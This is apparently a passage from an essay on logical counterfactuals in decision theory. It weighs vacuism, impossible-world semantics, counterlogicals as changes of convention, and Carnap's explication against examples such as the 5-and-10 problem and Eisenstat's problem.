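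Tests like this are most useful for eliminating accounts whose advice leads to low payoffs. They can't distinguish accounts that give the same advice for different reasons. In the 5-and-10 problem, modal UDT takes the 10 dollars if 10 comes first in its search order, and so does an agent that uses interventions. But PA proves that taking the 5 would have given modal UDT any payoff you like, while the intervention gives a payoff of 5 dollars.

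## Whether the disagreement is about meaning

An account based on provable implication and one based on interventions can both imply that an agent should take the 10 dollars, yet give different answers about what taking the 5 would have paid. The difference may be about a fact or about the meaning of "would". Philosophers have long had the same kind of dispute about whether any counterpossible, a conditional with an impossible antecedent, is false.

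### The case that all counterpossibles are true

Suppose one person claims that whales would behave differently if they were fish, and another claims that they would behave just as they do now. The two claims seem to conflict. On the orthodox view, called vacuism, both are true, because whales are mammals by nature and so presumably could not have been fish. Williamson uses this pair to introduce the view in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*.

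The philosopher Williamson, in *Counterpossibles*, defends it with a short argument:

1. A counterfactual is about what holds if its antecedent holds. Its truth should therefore depend only on the possible worlds where the antecedent is true, and on which of those make the consequent true.
2. An impossible antecedent is true in no possible world. Nothing is left to distinguish one consequent from another, so all counterpossibles have the same truth value.
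3. "If φ were true, φ would be true" is always true, even when φ is impossible.
4. So all counterpossibles are true.

The obvious objection to counting all counterfactuals with impossible antecedents as true is that some seem false. An example is "if the philosopher Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared". Williamson explains this by a rule of thumb that people apply without noticing: having accepted "if φ, then ψ", they reject "if φ, then not ψ". We picture Hobbes doing geometry alone in his room, conclude that the children would not have cared, and so reject the claim that they would, without considering that squaring the circle is impossible. The rule works when the antecedent is possible, as it usually is, but misleads us when it is impossible. People make a similar mistake with "every dolphin in Oxford has arms and legs",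 which sounds false but is true in standard logic because there are no dolphins in Oxford.

Williamson's best evidence comes from mathematics. Suppose there were a largest prime, p. Then p! + 1 would be prime, because no prime up to p divides it. It would also be composite, because it is larger than p. The usual proof that there is no largest prime needs both conditionals, although together they break the rule of thumb.

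Opponents of vacuism also appeal to proofs by contradiction. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, object that if every impossible antecedent implies everything, we can't tell a substantive hypothesis from an absurd one. But vacuism is only a claim about which conditionals are true, and each step in a proof must also be justified. On Williamson's view, it is true that 2 + 2 would be 5 if Fermat's last theorem were false, but Andrew Wiles couldn't have shortened his proof of the theorem by citing that conditional, because he had no way to establish it without first proving the theorem.

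In Eisenstat's problem, A() returns 2. Returning 1 seems to lead to a payoff of 10, although PA proves that A() = 1 implies a payoff of 0. Since "A() = 1" is arithmetically false, a vacuist accepts both "if A() had returned 1, the payoff would have been 10" and "if A() had returned 1, the payoff would have been 0". The vacuist thus keeps the intuition that the first is true and gives up only the intuition that the second is false. But Eisenstat needed the second intuition to refute the proof-length conjecture. If vacuism is right, and a "legitimate" consequence is just a true one, the conjecture is trivially correct.

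Vacuism also suggests a different explanation of why proof length seemed promising. Williamson says that when an antecedent implies both ψ and its negation, we accept whichever one we reach first and reject the other. Garrabrant's comparison of proof lengths looks like a formal version of this process. Williamson thinks that philosophers who believe in impossible worlds mistake the order in which we reach conclusions for a fact about which worlds are closer. He could similarly argue that proof length explains our judgements without making them correct.

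*Does Williamson's Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?* (2026) describes the worry that a theory that fits all our intuitions may be overfitting to errors. We apply rules of thumb quickly and without reflection, so their mistakes feel as intuitive as their successes. Anyone who adjusts a definition of logical counterfactuals until it gives the expected answer on every small problem risks this kind of overfitting.

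None of this helps an agent choose. Vacuism gives every refuted action every payoff, so the agent can't rank such an action against any other. Probabilities don't help either, according to Williamson. If φ holds nowhere, it entails both ψ and not ψ, so each should have probability 1 given φ, but the two probabilities have to add up to 1. A logical inductor can give an answer only because its early prices for some refutable sentences are above 0.

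### Impossible worlds

*Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French and colleagues, 2017) defends the common-sense view that some counterpossibles are true and others false. A semantics for this view adds impossible worlds to the possible ones. Each impossible world is a set of sentences, which may be inconsistent or incomplete. A counterfactual is true when its consequent holds in the closest worlds where its antecedent holds, as on Stalnaker and Lewis's account, but those worlds may be impossible.

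This account can handle the Hobbes example, since the closest worlds where he squares the circle can be ones where the children don't care. A defender could also allow the proof about primes by saying that mathematicians consider only impossible worlds where the steps of their proof still work. Context would then have to determine which worlds count.

The payoff if A() had returned 1 depends on which worlds count as closest. It is 0 if those worlds keep everything PA proves, and 10 if they keep the code of U() and the consistency of PA but drop some of PA's theorems. Using impossible worlds allows either answer and doesn't favour one.

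Kocurek and Jerzak's *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals* proves that, if the basic semantics puts no constraints on which worlds are closest, the only valid inferences involving counterfactuals are those that remain valid when each counterfactual is replaced with its own letter. Without such constraints, even "if φ were true, φ would be true" can fail.

### Counterlogicals as changes of convention

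Kocurek and Jerzak think that both sides are partly right. They begin with the sentence "if Pluto were a planet, Ceres and Eris would be planets too". The sentence is false if we keep the current definition of "planet" and imagine that Pluto had cleared other objects from its orbit, because Ceres and Eris still wouldn't have cleared theirs. It is true if we leave the solar system as it is and imagine a looser definition, in which case the antecedent changes what "planet" means.

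Kocurek and Jerzak argue that counterlogicals work in the same way. Consider the Liar sentence, "This sentence is not true." It seems false that if the Liar were both true and not true, the moon would be made of green cheese. But if the speaker adds that "and" and "not" have their ordinary classical meanings, the conditional becomes hard to deny, because on those meanings a contradiction implies everything. They conclude that a counterlogical can be false only if it changes the meanings of its logical words, and that vacuism is correct if those meanings stay fixed. They also prove that their semantics has the same logic as the one with impossible worlds, so no pattern of inference in their basic language can decide between the two.

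The antecedent "A() had returned 1" is about arithmetic, and Kocurek and Jerzak say only that "maybe" their treatment extends to mathematical antecedents. If it does, the sentence has two readings:

- If "A()", "1" and the rest of arithmetic keep their meanings, every payoff follows.
- If "A()" may refer to a different program, one that returns 1, then U() runs that program, checks whether PA is consistent, and returns 10.

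The second reading resembles Taylor's policy-dependent source code, which also replaces the impossible antecedent with a coherent one. The reading has a similar difficulty with duplicates, because changing what "A()" refers to does not affect a copy of the agent that someone else wrote under another name.

One of Kocurek and Jerzak's linguistic tests also counts against this reading. In an argument about how to classify Pluto, "I consider Pluto to be a planet" sounds natural, because a speaker can settle the matter by adopting a definition. "I consider Pluto to be more than 10²² kg" sounds odd, and so does "I consider A() to have returned 1". This suggests that people who ask what would have happened aren't proposing a new use for the program's name. The evidence is weak, but it makes the second reading look more like a replacement for the original question than an interpretation of it.

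### Three layers of worlds

Huang and Wen keep the impossible worlds but sort them, because they think some impossibilities should disrupt our reasoning more than others. If gold had atomic number 50, it would presumably still be a metal. Gold could not have had that atomic number, yet we go on using ordinary logic when we suppose that it did. Their system therefore has three layers:

- worlds that are possible in the fullest sense
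- worlds that obey classical logic but violate the nature of things, such as one where gold has atomic number 50
- "anti-logical" worlds, where even "φ and ψ" can be true while φ is false.

If logic alone doesn't rule out the antecedent, the relevant worlds all obey classical logic. Otherwise, the relevant worlds come from the third layer. A stronger version of the system requires at least one relevant world for every antecedent, so no conditional is true merely because there are no worlds to check. Huang and Wen prove that both versions are sound and complete. They also prove that both are decidable, so a computer can determine whether any given formula is valid.

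Huang and Wen don't discuss programs, and it isn't obvious where "A() returned 1" belongs. Refuting it takes axioms of arithmetic as well as the laws of logic, which suggests the second layer, where logic would still apply but some arithmetic could fail. But they put "Hobbes squared the circle", which is also a mathematical impossibility, in the third layer. If we follow that example, a world where A() returns 1 need not respect even the simplest inferences about the payoff.

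Whichever layer we choose, we still need a *selection function*, the part of the model that picks out the relevant worlds for each antecedent. The logic restricts this function but doesn't fully determine it. In the second layer, for instance, the function could pick worlds where PA holds and the payoff is 0, or worlds where some axiom of PA fails and the payoff is 10. We can't use a decision procedure for validity to choose between them, because neither payoff follows in every model.

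### Banning the phrase

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a test for whether a dispute is merely verbal. The parties stop using the disputed word and see whether they still disagree about something that was part of the original dispute. Two people who argue about whether Pluto is a planet may agree about its mass, its orbit and the objects near it, in which case they disagree at most about which definition astronomers should use.

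To apply the test here, we have to ban "logical counterfactual" and also "would have", since the same argument could continue in those words. Each account then needs a name of its own for the number it assigns to an action:

- A *proof payoff* of an action is any payoff that PA proves the action implies.
- The *substitution payoff* is what U() returns after someone replaces A() with a constant.
- The *market payoff* is the expected payoff conditional on the action, according to a particular logical inductor.

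In Eisenstat's problem with an unlimited search, action 1 has a proof payoff of 0, a substitution payoff of 10 and a limiting market payoff of 0. Everyone can accept all three statements, which settles the argument if it was only about which number to call "what would have happened".

Some disagreements about theorems remain after the ban because they don't depend on the banned words. Demski suspects that a wrong hypothesis about Newcomb's problem can keep its influence over a logical inductor forever, while a commenter thinks the right hypothesis might displace it. A proof would help resolve this, but renaming the inductor's prices would not. The proof-length conjecture, by contrast, links short proofs to "legitimate" counterfactuals, so banning that term leaves some facts about the lengths of proofs but no conjecture to refute.

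People may also want the notion for different purposes. Someone who wants to know whether the agent that always outputs Low made a mistake needs a value for High, and proof payoffs are useless for this because PA proves every payoff for High. But a person designing a modal UDT agent can use proof payoffs, because the search order prevents that agent from acting on a spurious one. These two people need not disagree about anything, since each can choose a suitable number once they have said what they want it for.

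The third kind of disagreement is about what to do. Imagine two programmers who are building agents for the repeated choice between 5 and 10 dollars, using the logical inductor with the rich trader. They agree on the following numbers:

| Action | Market payoff | Substitution payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take 5 | about $5 | $5 |
| Take 10 | about 10 cents | $10 |

The first programmer tells the agent to maximise the market payoff, and it takes 5. The second tells it to maximise the substitution payoff, and it takes 10. The two programs do different things and earn different amounts, even though neither programmer has used a banned word or misunderstood the other, so their dispute is not verbal. If both want more money, they can easily resolve it by running the two agents and comparing the earnings.

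By contrast, when modal UDT and an agent that uses interventions both take the 10 dollars, they disagree only about the payoff of taking the 5. Giving proof payoffs and substitution payoffs separate names resolves that disagreement, unless someone needs a value for the untaken action.

Newcomb's problem is a harder case. Both sides agree that one-boxers leave with more money and that the contents of the boxes are fixed before the choice, but they still disagree about whether to take one box or two. Part of this may be verbal, because "rational" can describe either the choice or the kind of agent one would want to be. But someone facing the boxes still has to take one or two. Chalmers suggests that some disputes about what one ought to do are *bedrock* disputes, in which the parties have no more basic terms for stating their disagreement. The dispute over Newcomb's problem may be one of them.

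### One notion, several, or none

Suppose people still want to know which definition deserves the original name. Their answer will depend on what they think the name refers to.

There may be a single intended notion that people understand imperfectly. Garrabrant seems to have had this in mind when he left "legitimate counterfactual consequence" undefined. He said that the term points to a concept people have some intuitions about, and hoped that his readers were thinking of the same one. The best argument for this position is that researchers treat their definitions as something that can be wrong. The workshop participants had no definition of "legitimate", yet many accepted Eisenstat's example as a counterexample to a conjecture they had failed to refute. That would make little sense if they had only been choosing how to use a word.

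Their agreement could have other causes, though. The participants had similar training, and causal decision theorists would reject one of Garrabrant's own examples, about Newcomb's problem. A shared rule of thumb like Williamson's could also produce shared intuitions without a shared concept. In a discussion with Leong, one commenter doubted that any notion of counterfactuals is fundamentally better than what people already use. The commenter compared a bad decision in Newcomb's problem to an image classifier mistaking a dog for a cat. One would look for the cause in the classifier's training, and wouldn't expect the error to reveal a deep truth about images. Leong replied that if humans had died out and left many classifiers behind, one could study them to work out what humans had meant by "dog", even though much of the classifiers' behaviour would only reflect their flaws.

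Williamson also believes that counterfactuals have a single meaning, but he gives less weight to intuitions about particular cases. He points out that logicians came to understand "every" through general theories, and had to overrule some strong intuitions on the way. This makes the position easier to defend against isolated intuitions. But the general theory he favours is vacuism, which gives counterfactuals a meaning that can't guide a choice between refuted actions.

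A second possibility is that there are several notions of counterfactual, each suited to a different job. Demski distinguishes *linguistic* counterfactuals, which people use in ordinary talk, from *decision-theoretic* ones, which an agent uses to plan. He thinks a linguistic counterfactual is a conditional probability judged from a point of view other than the speaker's present one. "If it had rained, we would not have come" makes sense from the speakers' point of view that morning, when they didn't yet know the weather. Sometimes the point of view is that of a reasonable third party. A decision-theoretic counterfactual has to provide a value for an action even if the agent already knows it won't take that action. Demski doesn't think his analysis of linguistic counterfactuals helps directly with decision-theoretic ones.

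Demski also shows how unclear linguistic counterfactuals can be by asking whether Nixon would have been elected president if calcium were always ionic. He is torn between "no", because a change to chemistry changes everything, "yes", because we should keep history as similar as possible, and "I don't know", because he can't tell what connection the speaker has in mind.

The strongest reason for having several notions is that different uses have conflicting requirements. A mathematician who supposes that there is a largest prime wants to derive a contradiction, since that completes the proof. An agent that supposes it takes action 1 needs a single ranking, so contradictory payoffs would be useless to it. One conditional is unlikely to serve both purposes well.

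But some jobs, such as guiding a choice and judging it, are hard to separate. If I tell an agent that it should have taken action 1, I presumably rely on the same value that should have guided its choice. If guiding and judging used unrelated notions, an agent could follow the right guide and still deserve criticism for doing so. Separating the jobs also doesn't settle Eisenstat's problem, because those who defend 0 and those who defend 10 can both be looking for a guide to choice.

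The third position is that there is no fact about the right counterfactuals beyond whether they are coherent and useful. Demski's subjective theory is close to this, since it imposes a few rules and otherwise lets agents disagree. Counterfactual nonrealism is the stronger view that there are no facts about untaken actions at all. Kocurek and Jerzak take a similar view of logic. They hold that no convention for using words like "not" is correct or incorrect, but some serve a given purpose better than others. One could hold the same view about the word "would".

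This position explains the lack of progress well. Every observation concerns the action the agent took, and every theorem concerns a definition someone has already chosen. If neither can identify the right value for an untaken action, perhaps there is no right value. Its proponents also don't have to explain what could make one impossible world really closer than another.

The word "useful" raises a difficulty, because calling a definition useful seems to mean that agents would do better with it than without it, which is itself a counterfactual. Leong argues that this circularity is unavoidable because counterfactuals make sense only from within counterfactual reasoning. He thinks people have counterfactuals because evolution favoured creatures that reasoned this way. But to explain why that reasoning worked well, we have to consider what would have happened to creatures that lacked it. Testing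 a theory also requires counterfactual reasoning, since we have to know which results would have counted against it.

We can avoid part of the circle by running two programs and comparing what they earn. Taylor pointed out to Leong that nobody can test what a theory implies about the alternatives to a single event, so experimenters create several situations and assume they are alike in the relevant ways. We need a similar assumption to use the comparison between programs to advise another agent, and deciding what counts as "relevant" may again require counterfactuals.

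I think some definitions are better than others despite Leong's circle. We can still reject one that ranks each of two actions above the other, or one that leads agents to take the 5 dollars. The circle does cast doubt on whether we can explain counterfactuals entirely in other terms, such as proofs or probabilities. Leong doesn't believe that a true notion of counterfactuals exists in the world, but he thinks people can examine their intuitions and build a more consistent theory from them.

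### Carnap's explication

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a way to choose a definition without assuming that exactly one is correct. In this method, which he called *explication*, one replaces a vague everyday concept with a more exact one for some purpose. Carnap required the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple. The similarity need not be perfect, and simplicity matters least. By "fruitful" he meant that the concept lets people state many general laws or, if it is a logical concept, prove many theorems.

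His example was "fish". The word once covered more or less any animal that lived in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excluded whales, because they could say much more about the animals that remained. That was a good reason for the change, but they hadn't discovered that everyone had misunderstood the old word, and they couldn't have proved that the new concept was the right one.

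The accounts of logical counterfactuals do well on different requirements. Provable implication is exact and has led to results such as Fallenstein's optimality theorem, but it gives 0 in Eisenstat's problem. Replacing A() with a constant is simple and matches most people's judgements about small examples, but it becomes inexact as soon as the universe contains an unlabelled copy of the agent. Conditional expectation fits well with learning from experience, but it is exact only after someone has chosen an inductor and a day, and it has no limiting value for a refuted action.

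On this approach, a theorem can support a definition by giving evidence that it is fruitful, even without proving that it captures the intended notion. Counting theorems would be a poor measure of fruitfulness, because it would favor provable implication, which can draw on a well-developed logic of provability. Fallenstein's theorem matters more than most because it is about what agents earn, and a guide to choice is meant to improve what they earn.

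P. F. Strawson objected to Carnap that replacing a concept with a more exact one changes the subject, and leaves anyone who was puzzled by the everyday notion still puzzled. The objection is serious if the aim is to understand what people mean by "would have", but it has less force if the aim is to build an agent, which needs a procedure that works whether or not it matches ordinary usage.

So explication can make the choice of a definition rational without making it provable. Two people might agree about every theorem and every payoff, yet one might prefer provable implication because it is exact, and the other interventions because they give 10 in Eisenstat's problem. Neither would have made a mathematical mistake, but they could still give each other reasons, and new results could change their minds. For example, an exact rule for which logical links to cut would remove the main argument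 against interventions.
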